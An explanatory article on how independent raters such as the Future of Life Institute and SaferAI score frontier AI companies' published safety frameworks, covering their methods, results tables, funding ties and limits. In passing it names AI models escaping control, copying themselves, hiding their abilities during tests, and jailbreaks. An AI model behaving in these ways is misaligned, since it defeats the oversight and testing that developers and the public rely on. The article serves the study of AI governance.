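# Independent ratings of frontier AI developers' safety practices

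## What the ratings measure and why they exist

Since 2024, several non-profits and independent researchers have rated how carefully frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, manage risk. The ratings mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The raters have no legal power over the companies. They rely on what the companies publish or tell them on request, and on what journalists and other researchers have found.

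There is no settled list of frontier developers, so raters use different criteria to choose which companies to cover. The July 2026 edition of the best-known rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral. The institute considered each company's standing on a public leaderboard of models and its continued investment, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a rating for the French non-profit SaferAI, covers the twelve companies that had published a policy on catastrophic risk. It adds Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA but omits Mistral and the three Chinese companies, so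 the two lists have only five companies in common.

### Safety frameworks and model cards

SaferAI looked for a safety framework, which is a company's published account of how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks use an if-then rule. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, runs dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help cause serious harm), and promises particular safeguards if the model has that ability.

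OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical weapons, described in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is a fair example. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and its report compares twelve frameworks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what was possible with the tools available in 2021. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI promises to have suitable security during development and not to release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without a human. Safeguards for a Critical model must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has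 no plans to release it.

The safeguards include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, monitoring of how people use it, and protection against theft of the model. Companies have already had to apply such rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added this protection without needing proof that the models were dangerous.

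The frameworks differ a good deal in their commitments and the risks they cover. METR found that all twelve include safeguards on deployment, but only nine define capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. Those conditions are one kind of pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if danger passes a stated point and safeguards are not ready. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as well as weapons and cyberattacks, while Cohere's mostly covers more ordinary harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

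The other document raters rely on is the model card, or system card, which a company publishes with a particular model to report its tests and known risks. OpenAI listed five that it had published between the Seoul summit of May 2024 and the Paris summit of February 2025, including those for GPT-4o and o1. A model card shows what the company did with one model, but not whether it will do the same with the next. In a framework, by contrast, the company makes promises about models that may not exist yet.

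### From the first framework to the Seoul summit

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. For some months, only a few companies had them. On 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai.

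*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) is more specific than most summit declarations. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this in a framework by the next summit, in France. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. A closing line adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

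The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It may also change its approach over time if it publicly explains why. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

Still, the Seoul commitments gave outsiders something to compare. Companies had published research papers and blog posts about safety before, but these varied so much in amount and form that it was hard to compare one company with another. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, predicted at the time that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety".

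Legislators have since built on the frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though what would count as a violation is still unclear.

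### Who the raters are

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has published its AI Safety Index since November 2024. A panel of outside experts, seven of them in 2026, reads a file of evidence on each company and grades the company from A to F. According to the institute's *Finances* page, its largest donor by far is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose 2021 gift still serves partly as an endowment. Elon Musk, who now owns one of the rated companies, funded the institute's first research grants about a decade ago. Today the institute refuses money from AI companies and governments. It spent about $46 million in 2025 on activities including grants and media work.

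SaferAI, founded in 2023, works mostly on standards for managing AI risk. It scores the written frameworks against a long checklist adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It does not publish a full list of its funders. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, says only that they are institutions and private donors from the wider AI safety community. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 of the United Arab Emirates, one of the companies it rates, write its framework.

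AI Lab Watch is the work of one person. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes a site that lists what frontier developers should do for safety and evaluates some of them against that list, and calls it "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch, but admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* to not feeling "great about the numbers" and to seeing the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford University have run the narrower Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose.

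Several of the raters have ties to the same donor, the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn. He sits on the Future of Life Institute's five-member board and has donated to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants that advisers recommended Tallinn make in 2025, partly as pledges to match other donations. They include $311,000 for SaferAI, $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which had been unfunded, $548,000 for METR, and $919,000 for FAR.AI, a research non-profit that tests models. Two more were for organisations led by members of the Index's 2026 panel. Tallinn also led the first large investment round in Anthropic, in 2021.

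None of this shows that a funder has changed a score. The institute states that no donor influences its positions, apart from Tallinn, who is one of its five board members. But several of the raters rely on the same small group of people and funders, who came together over a concern about catastrophe, and this probably affects what they choose to rate.

### Writing, conduct and behaviour

A rating may cover what a company writes, what it does, or how its models behave, and a company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For biological weapons, the writing is the passage in the company's framework that promises to test for the danger. The conduct is whether the company ran the tests, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and whether it let independent experts try too. The behaviour is how the released model responds when someone asks it for help with a pathogen.

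SaferAI scores only companies' published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute tries to cover practice and results as well, with separate parts of its Index for published frameworks, for the tests a company has carried out, and for a category that includes models' results on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The overall grade combines these with governance and openness, so it does not certify how safely any single model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

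A company's written safety policies may not match its conduct. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues note. A company may also take precautions that it never describes.

Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, but they learn about a company's conduct mostly from what the company writes. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, would like to grade whether companies protect their models from theft, but it cannot because companies rarely disclose this. The institute also sends each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered in 2026, but it cannot independently verify the answers and has to assume that official reports are true. So when a company scores badly, it is often hard to tell whether the company is careless or just secretive.

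### Why rate the companies at all

Raters most often justify their ratings by the pressure they put on companies' reputations. Companies compete for scarce researchers and want to stay on good terms with regulators, so a poor public ranking could hurt them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told TIME magazine in 2025 that the aim was to make it easy to see which companies are "walking the walk" (the Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the article). But Stelling and colleagues concede that a company might write strong commitments mainly to look good, and a rater who scores only the written commitments would reward it for that.

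Their other main argument is that comparing companies shows which safety practices are feasible. A company that has not published detailed danger thresholds can reply that the science is too young for anyone to do so, but that reply is much weaker once a competitor has published them. The comparison also gives companies that lag behind a worked example to copy. Stein-Perlman made a related argument in *AI companies commitments* that a company that finds a good practice should announce it, and demonstrate it where relevant, partly because announcing it makes the company more likely to carry it out.

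Ratings also help people who have to make decisions about these companies. Regulators can use them to see whether frameworks comply with the law, and which gaps are so common that the law should address them. Investors can use them to judge their exposure to a disaster or a lawsuit. A business that builds a developer's model into its own product takes on some of that developer's risks, so it presumably wants to know what they are.

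### The weakest developer

For catastrophic risk, there is a case for looking first at the lowest-rated companies. If an engineered pathogen escapes, or a company loses control of a powerful system, the harm does not stop at that company's customers, and it may be irreversible. Older industries such as aviation became safer by learning from accidents, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but that method fails if the first accident is global.

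Safety improvements at the top-rated companies barely reduce the total risk if the lowest-rated company remains far more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies can each build a model capable of causing a global catastrophe. Four are careful and each have a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, while the fifth is careless and has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one company causes a catastrophe that year is 1 − (0.999⁴ × 0.95), or about 5.4%. Halving the risk at all four careful companies lowers the total only to about 5.2%, whereas halving it at the careless one lowers it to about 2.9%.

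The argument depends on the careless company having a model powerful enough to do the damage. A reckless developer with a weak model may be fairly harmless, and the leading developers are likely to meet each new danger first, before anyone has practice in handling it. So a low grade matters more the closer a company is to the frontier. A ranking can also omit the developer with the weakest safety practices. SaferAI, for example, rates only companies that have published a safety framework.

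Careless companies also affect careful ones, because a company that stops to fix a problem may lose ground to one that carries on. Several frontier developers now make this argument. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. Their concern is reasonable, but if every company waits for the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Little has yet replaced the promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the institute's findings that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

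### Validity and reliability

Any rating, whether of AI developers or of restaurants, can be judged on its reliability and its validity. A rating is reliable if different raters, or the same rater twice, reach the same score from the same evidence. It is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Suppose two hygiene inspectors mark restaurants on their cleaning manuals without entering the kitchens, and both give the same marks. Their marks are reliable but may not be valid, because diners want to know whether the kitchen is clean, and a restaurant with a dirty kitchen can have an excellent manual.

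A rating of an AI developer is valid if its score tracks how careful the company actually is. SaferAI's checklist may not meet this standard, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They take each framework at face value and give credit for a process without being able to tell whether the company has designed it well.

Ratings may also be unreliable because different reviewers can score the same evidence differently. SaferAI gives a framework 25% on an item it addresses "partially" and 50% on one it addresses "moderately", and reasonable people could disagree about which applies. Several SaferAI researchers review the scores, and SaferAI publishes the reasoning and quotations behind each one so that readers can challenge them. The Future of Life Institute lets each panellist decide how much weight to give each item assessed, then averages the panellists' grades. It keeps the individual grades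 confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed on a C or split between A and F.

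## Scoring companies' written safety policies against a checklist

SaferAI scores each company on a single document, its safety framework. SaferAI's researchers compare the document with a list of things they think a framework should contain, and express the result as a percentage. They leave out model cards, research papers and reports of how the company behaves. This makes the rating narrow, but anyone can read the same document and check the score.

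### Where the 65 criteria come from

The list comes from a risk-management framework that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues proposed in 2025. It combines what AI companies already do with older practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. As Stelling and colleagues summarise it, a company needs to do four things:

- Risk identification: sort the known risks, look for unknown ones, and work out how each could lead to harm.
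- Risk analysis and evaluation: decide how much risk is acceptable and set measurable thresholds.
- Risk treatment: choose safeguards and keep checking that they work.
- Risk governance: settle who makes the decisions and who checks them.

Stelling and colleagues split these four dimensions into 65 criteria. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Companies can meet some criteria in two ways. For example, a company that does not run rigorous tests itself can still get full marks if it brings in outsiders to run them.

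Much of the second dimension depends on two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model has become, for example by its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by the share of "jailbreaks" (attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help) that succeed. The company sets a threshold for each in advance and links them with an if-then rule. If the hacking score reaches a certain level, the jailbreak success rate must be below, say, 1%. If the company cannot meet that limit, it stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

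The 1% should follow from the company's risk tolerance, the most risk it says it will accept, stated as likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of its model causing a billion-dollar cyberattack. It estimates that without safeguards, a model above the hacking threshold would raise the chance to 1 in 100. The safeguards then have to cut the risk a hundredfold. If risk falls in proportion to the number of successful jailbreaks, and every jailbreak would succeed without safeguards, the success rate must be no higher than 1%. Campos and colleagues also want a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

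No company has published a calculation like this, and doing one well would be hard. But if a company states its risk tolerance, outsiders can hold it to that. If it later relaxes its safeguards, they can see whether it has also decided to accept more risk.

### How SaferAI gives marks

A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues wanted to distinguish a company that never mentions a subject from one that barely mentions it. A company gets 10% for showing that it knows about a practice but giving almost no details, and 75% for a detailed account with minor gaps.

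A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a vague one such as "we may consider", because one purpose of a framework is to settle decisions before a risk appears, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine them. A company that leaves itself discretion can sometimes recover the lost points by letting an independent auditor check what it does.

One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, checking the reasoning and whether similar passages had received similar scores at different companies. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. They read over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words explaining their 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. The review was a careful check for consistency, but it tests reliability less well than having two people score everything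 separately, because the reviewers started from someone else's scores.

### One criterion, two companies

Meta and Google DeepMind are one point apart overall but far apart on one of the risk tolerance criteria. For this criterion, SaferAI looks for a clear statement of the most risk the company will accept in each area it covers. The company can state this limit as a number, such as deaths from a chemical weapon or money lost to a cyberattack, or simply describe a scenario.

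Meta got 75%, the highest mark of the twelve. For each area, its framework lists the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", including widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale fraud and scams. Readers can see which outcomes Meta chose, even if they think it chose the wrong ones.

Google DeepMind scored 10%. It links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. For misalignment, it explicitly declines to set a tolerance because it considers its thresholds there exploratory. Almost any decision could fit the wording, so an outsider could hardly show that Google DeepMind had exceeded its tolerance.

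xAI falls between them with 50%. It gives a figure for misuse, of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it has no tolerance for losing control of a model.

Meta's list of outcomes covers severity but not likelihood, so its mark may look generous. Meta presumably accepts some small chance of each outcome, since it could only rule them all out by building nothing. SaferAI has a separate criterion for whether a company states its tolerance as severity combined with probability. Meta gets 10% on that criterion, for hoping that the field will get better at quantifying risk. OpenAI also gets 10%. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what chance of this it would accept. When Stelling and colleagues combine all the criteria on setting a tolerance, Meta still has the best score, at 22%.

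### The results for twelve companies

No company gets half marks in any dimension, let alone overall. The table gives the scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
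| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

Anthropic comes first mainly because of governance, where it is 11 points ahead of any other company. Under its framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or deploy models. Staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. It also scores 100% for specifying how often it will test its models, in terms of both time and added computing power.

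OpenAI leads in identifying and analysing risks. It divides the danger of a model acting on its own into several categories, including copying itself and hiding its abilities during tests. Its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on each model and advises the leadership, earns 90%. However, the leadership can make decisions without the group, and OpenAI gets 0% on internal audit.

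Governance also explains G42's third place. It has a risk committee of named executives and promises annual external audits, and SaferAI gives it 90% for each. Meta and Google DeepMind fall behind mainly on governance. Meta describes in some detail how particular attacks might unfold, but says much less about who would decide what to do. Google DeepMind refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies".

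xAI scores above the median for identifying and analysing risks. Its description of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, in five concrete steps, is the best that SaferAI found in any framework. Yet it comes last on treatment. On protecting its models from theft, for instance, xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards".

Cohere, a Canadian company that mainly sells to businesses, is last or joint last in three of the four dimensions. Its policy leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and models that replicate themselves, because the company considers research on these dangers still too immature. Most other companies give no reason for leaving out a risk.

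Some of the best passages come from companies with low overall scores. Amazon, which spends nearly three pages on details such as its encryption standards, gets the top mark for security against theft, 74%. The South Korean internet company Naver promises to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the leaders in capability. The researchers suggest that the leaders could learn from these passages, but also that companies with weaker models may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

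### The peer ceiling

Different companies do well on different criteria, so SaferAI also calculates a peer ceiling. This is the score a company would get if it matched the best provision from any rated company on each criterion. Stelling and colleagues report a ceiling of 51% in their results but 54% in their summary, both about three times the median.

The two figures differ because the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is 28% in the results and 39% in the summary. The 28% is almost certainly a mistake, since OpenAI alone scores 28% in that dimension and other companies score higher on several of the criteria. For example, G42 gets 90% for describing how secure its models must be at each level of danger, while OpenAI gets 10%. Combining the best provisions must therefore give more than 28%. With 39%, the four dimensions average 54%, so 54% is probably the right overall figure.

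A few other numbers vary. G42's governance score is 38% in the tables but 42% in the discussion, and OpenAI's is 35% or 39%. *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, beSpacific's repost of an earlier text from the ratings site, puts Anthropic at 35% and the peer ceiling at 53%. These differences are small, but only one point separates Anthropic from OpenAI, and Meta from Google DeepMind, so it is safer to read each pair as tied.

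Governance has the highest ceiling, at 75%, but the median score is only 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy governance practices from banks and airlines but choose not to, whereas nobody has yet worked out good methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI. If so, poor governance scores are less excusable than poor risk analysis scores, because a company can appoint a risk committee without a scientific breakthrough.

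Still, the ceiling reflects only what companies are willing to publish. Nobody has shown that one company could carry out all these provisions at once, or that a practice that suits Naver would suit OpenAI.

### What nearly every framework lacks

Almost no company has a plan for finding risks it has not already thought of. Eight of the twelve score 0% on this and the other four score 10%. Most frameworks test for a fixed list of risks, usually some mix of weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework did set up a team to look for new categories of risk.

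The policies also contain few numbers. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI does better on AI that improves itself, where one of its thresholds is progress equivalent to the advance from its model o1 to its model o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scores above 10% for measurable thresholds on safeguards against misuse. For example, none promises to keep the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%, which would count as a measurable threshold.

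The weakest part of risk treatment is protection against a model escaping human control, where the median score is 6%. Anthropic promises to develop "an affirmative case" that such a model is safe, but gives no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches". These statements may accurately reflect the science, since nobody knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will behave safely, but they don't let outsiders tell how prepared either company is.

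Few companies give anyone the independence to challenge their decisions. Seven of the twelve score 0% on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk is also 0%. None promises to let outside testers write up their findings without interference, so a company could hire independent experts and suppress their conclusions without breaking its framework.

Several companies also measure danger against what competitors offer. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that matched a dangerous rival might not meet it. If one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably replies that fixed thresholds could penalise a careful company while less careful ones carry on. But this is an argument for companies to agree on common thresholds, which individual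 frameworks cannot achieve.

SaferAI's marks look harsh beside METR's counts in the previous section. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, but SaferAI gives no company more than 50% on halting development. The results differ mostly because METR recorded only whether a framework contains such a provision, while SaferAI also marks how firm and complete it is.

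### From a scale of five to percentages

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. It scored companies out of 5 and counted anything above 4 as strong. No company came close to that level, according to *Towards quantitative AI risk management*, a post by SaferAI researchers on the forum LessWrong. xAI scored lowest, Chow (2024) reported in TIME magazine. Campos told Chow that the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how companies handle risk.

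For that first edition, the researchers read everything the companies had published, including model cards and research papers. They later narrowed the scope to frameworks, for several reasons given by Stelling and colleagues. A framework is a standing promise, whereas a research paper may describe something the company tried once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic published work on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. If its current framework does not mention the practice, a rater cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, which could give them an unfair advantage. Model cards vary so much that even two from the same company are hard to compare.

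These are good reasons for the change, but it means a company that tests its models thoroughly and reports the results in its model cards gets no credit unless it also commits to the tests in its framework. This probably lowers the scores of companies with a lot of published safety research and a vague framework, and Google DeepMind seems to be one of them.

By July 2025, SaferAI had switched to percentage scores based on 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse than in the first edition, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. Since SaferAI had changed both the scale and the documents it read, the lower scores do not show that either company had become less careful.

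SaferAI has since kept its method fixed to track changes in the frameworks. xAI and Google DeepMind both rewrote theirs while the researchers were working on their paper. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify". It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also removed a figure from one threshold, which it had defined as AI speeding up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. SaferAI lowered the relevant marks in each case.

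Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may simplify its public document while improving its internal practices, or may have learned that its first promises were badly designed. They object that neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders cannot tell a sensible correction from a retreat. By contrast, they note that Anthropic explained at length why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

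Anthropic made that change in version 3.0 of its framework, which it published in February 2026 and calls "a comprehensive rewrite". SaferAI's 34% is for version 2.2, from May 2025. The new version introduces regular reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models, so it might gain marks for that and lose some on pausing. According to the Future of Life Institute, five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks by July 2026, though some still lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. Several of the scores in the table are therefore for documents that are now out of date.

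### Presence without quality

SaferAI cannot judge how well a company has designed a process, so a poorly designed process can score well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that earns marks for defining its danger thresholds clearly, even though it sets them so high that a dangerous model would pass. A company could also earn marks for promising an external audit and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence. To catch either problem, SaferAI would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work.

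A careful company can also score too low because it publishes little. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly, so silence is a failing. They accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but regard this as part of being accountable. This is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of accountability. The score is still not a good measure of care, because a company could publish less on its lawyers' advice and score lower without changing how it tests its models.

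Marks depend on judgement even when graders are only reading documents. Google DeepMind writes in its framework that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues cite this line as an example of the discretionary language that helps put Google DeepMind below Meta. But the same line helps earn Google DeepMind 75% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work, the highest mark of any company. OpenAI and xAI both get 50% for their commitments on halting development, although OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds and xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". SaferAI's published reasoning may contain good explanations for these scores, but another careful reader could easily have chosen different marks.

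### A demanding benchmark

SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational. It measures companies in a young industry against standards that airlines and nuclear plants developed over decades. Stelling and colleagues chose these standards because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. The low percentages therefore do not mean that companies carry out only a third or a fifth of what is possible today.

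The same companies can score much higher on an easier checklist. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, had earlier rapidly reviewed companies' safety policies against 42 practices recommended by the UK government. The top company scored 82%, and Amazon scored 58%, compared with the 18% SaferAI later gave it. The two assessments looked at different documents, so the comparison is rough. Both found Amazon strongest on security. The Leverhulme Centre praised Amazon's account of physical security at its data centres, and SaferAI gave the company the top mark for protecting models from theft.

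So the percentages mean little by themselves. They are more useful for comparing companies on the same checklist, or for finding a particular gap.

### The choice of weights

The order of the companies also depends on the weights, which SaferAI set by its own judgement. Anthropic ranks above OpenAI only because governance counts for a quarter of the total. On the other three dimensions, OpenAI averages about 33% and Anthropic 29%. If governance counted for less than about 19% and the other three dimensions were weighted equally, OpenAI would come first.

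No weight for governance is obviously correct. Someone who fears that commercial pressure will override safety would give it more weight, since committees and auditors exist to resist that pressure, while someone who thinks committees are easy to set up and ignore would give it less. The choice of weights matters less at the bottom of the table. Cohere scores below the median in all four dimensions, so no reasonable weighting would bring it near the top.

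### SaferAI and G42

G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which is a clear conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, but their account of the scoring process doesn't mention any separate arrangement for G42, such as having outsiders score it.

People from the organisation that scores G42's framework also advised the company on it, so a good score is less informative. There may have been no favouritism. An organisation that has thought hard about what a framework should contain will probably give useful advice, and a company that follows it will probably write a better framework.

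G42's rank also depends on its governance score. A well-informed adviser could perhaps help most with governance, because a company can promise committees and audits without solving any technical problem. On the other three dimensions, G42 averages about 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23%. It would fall behind Meta overall if governance counted for less than about 14% of the total. Anyone who distrusts G42's score can read SaferAI's reasoning or leave G42 out. Leaving it out would not change the other companies' scores, but it would lower the peer ceiling, because G42 supplies several of the best provisions.

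### Letter grades as an alternative

In 2024, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a different approach. Their rubric has a grader give a safety framework a letter from A to F on each of seven broad criteria, such as robustness. They did not grade any companies.

Stelling and colleagues object that a word like "robustness" names something important but doesn't specify which practices would achieve it. A company that got a D for robustness might not know what to change. SaferAI's checklist is much more specific. A company that got 0% for how often it tests its models can copy the three-month schedule in Naver's framework.

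But broad grades could catch some of what SaferAI misses. A company that defines its thresholds clearly but sets them too high still earns marks on SaferAI's checklist for having them. An expert grading the company for robustness could decide that the thresholds would fail in practice and give it a D. The expert would need to know a good deal about the danger in question, and a second expert might disagree, so broad grades could be more valid but less reliable.

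Stelling and colleagues expect that frameworks with high scores on their 65 criteria would also do well on a broader rubric. This is plausible for a framework that scores 90%, but less clear at the scores companies actually get. One framework may get 20% for detailed threat scenarios and another for a well-organised committee, and an expert might rate one much higher than the other.

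## Expert panels that grade a file of evidence

The Future of Life Institute has experts judge questions that SaferAI's checklist cannot answer, such as whether a company has set its danger thresholds too high. For its AI Safety Index, the institute's staff compile a file on each company, covering test results, lawsuits, lobbying and military contracts as well as written policies. Seven outside reviewers then read the file and grade the company, with no formula for turning the evidence into marks.

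### What the reviewers read

The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute groups them into six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): the tests a company has actually run on its flagship model, including dangerous-capability evaluations and testing by outsiders.
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use.
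- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the written framework, judged on SaferAI's four dimensions.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): disclosure, voluntary commitments and the company's stance on regulation.

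The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the file to the reviewers the same day. For each indicator, the file has a definition, a short argument for why it matters, and a summary of what each company has done, with links. It also lists relevant legal duties. On incident reporting, for example, reviewers could read that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and that OpenAI has no written policy of telling any outside body when a model exceeds the risk the company considers acceptable. The institute supplies the laws as context and does not treat compliance as a pass mark.

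Reviewers grade only the domains they know about, using a short description of what each letter means. In the Current Harms domain, a C means "occasional moderate failures" and an F means widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards. These standards are absolute, so all nine companies could pass or all nine could fail.

Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. A reviewer who thinks military use is the worst current harm can let it outweigh the other eight indicators, while another can almost ignore it. This lets reviewers respond to something unusual in the evidence, but it means two reviewers who agree on every fact may give different grades.

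### The survey

Public documents leave gaps, so the institute also sent each company a survey on 20 April. It has 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing before release, three on models used inside the company, and nine on safety practices and teams. Most are multiple choice, and companies may skip any of them. The institute publishes the answers in full and asks companies not to include anything confidential, so the survey is unlikely to reveal closely guarded information.

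Some of the survey answers give little detail. When asked how many technical staff work in each safety team, OpenAI and Anthropic named teams without giving numbers, while Z.ai reported ten or more people working on immediate product safety. The survey also asks whether the company has a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) controllable, safe and beneficial. OpenAI linked to a public plan, and Anthropic and Z.ai answered that they had internal ones. But the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

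A frank answer can also attract criticism. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after many of its staff had started using it. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier, but it made no such recommendation to companies that left the question blank.

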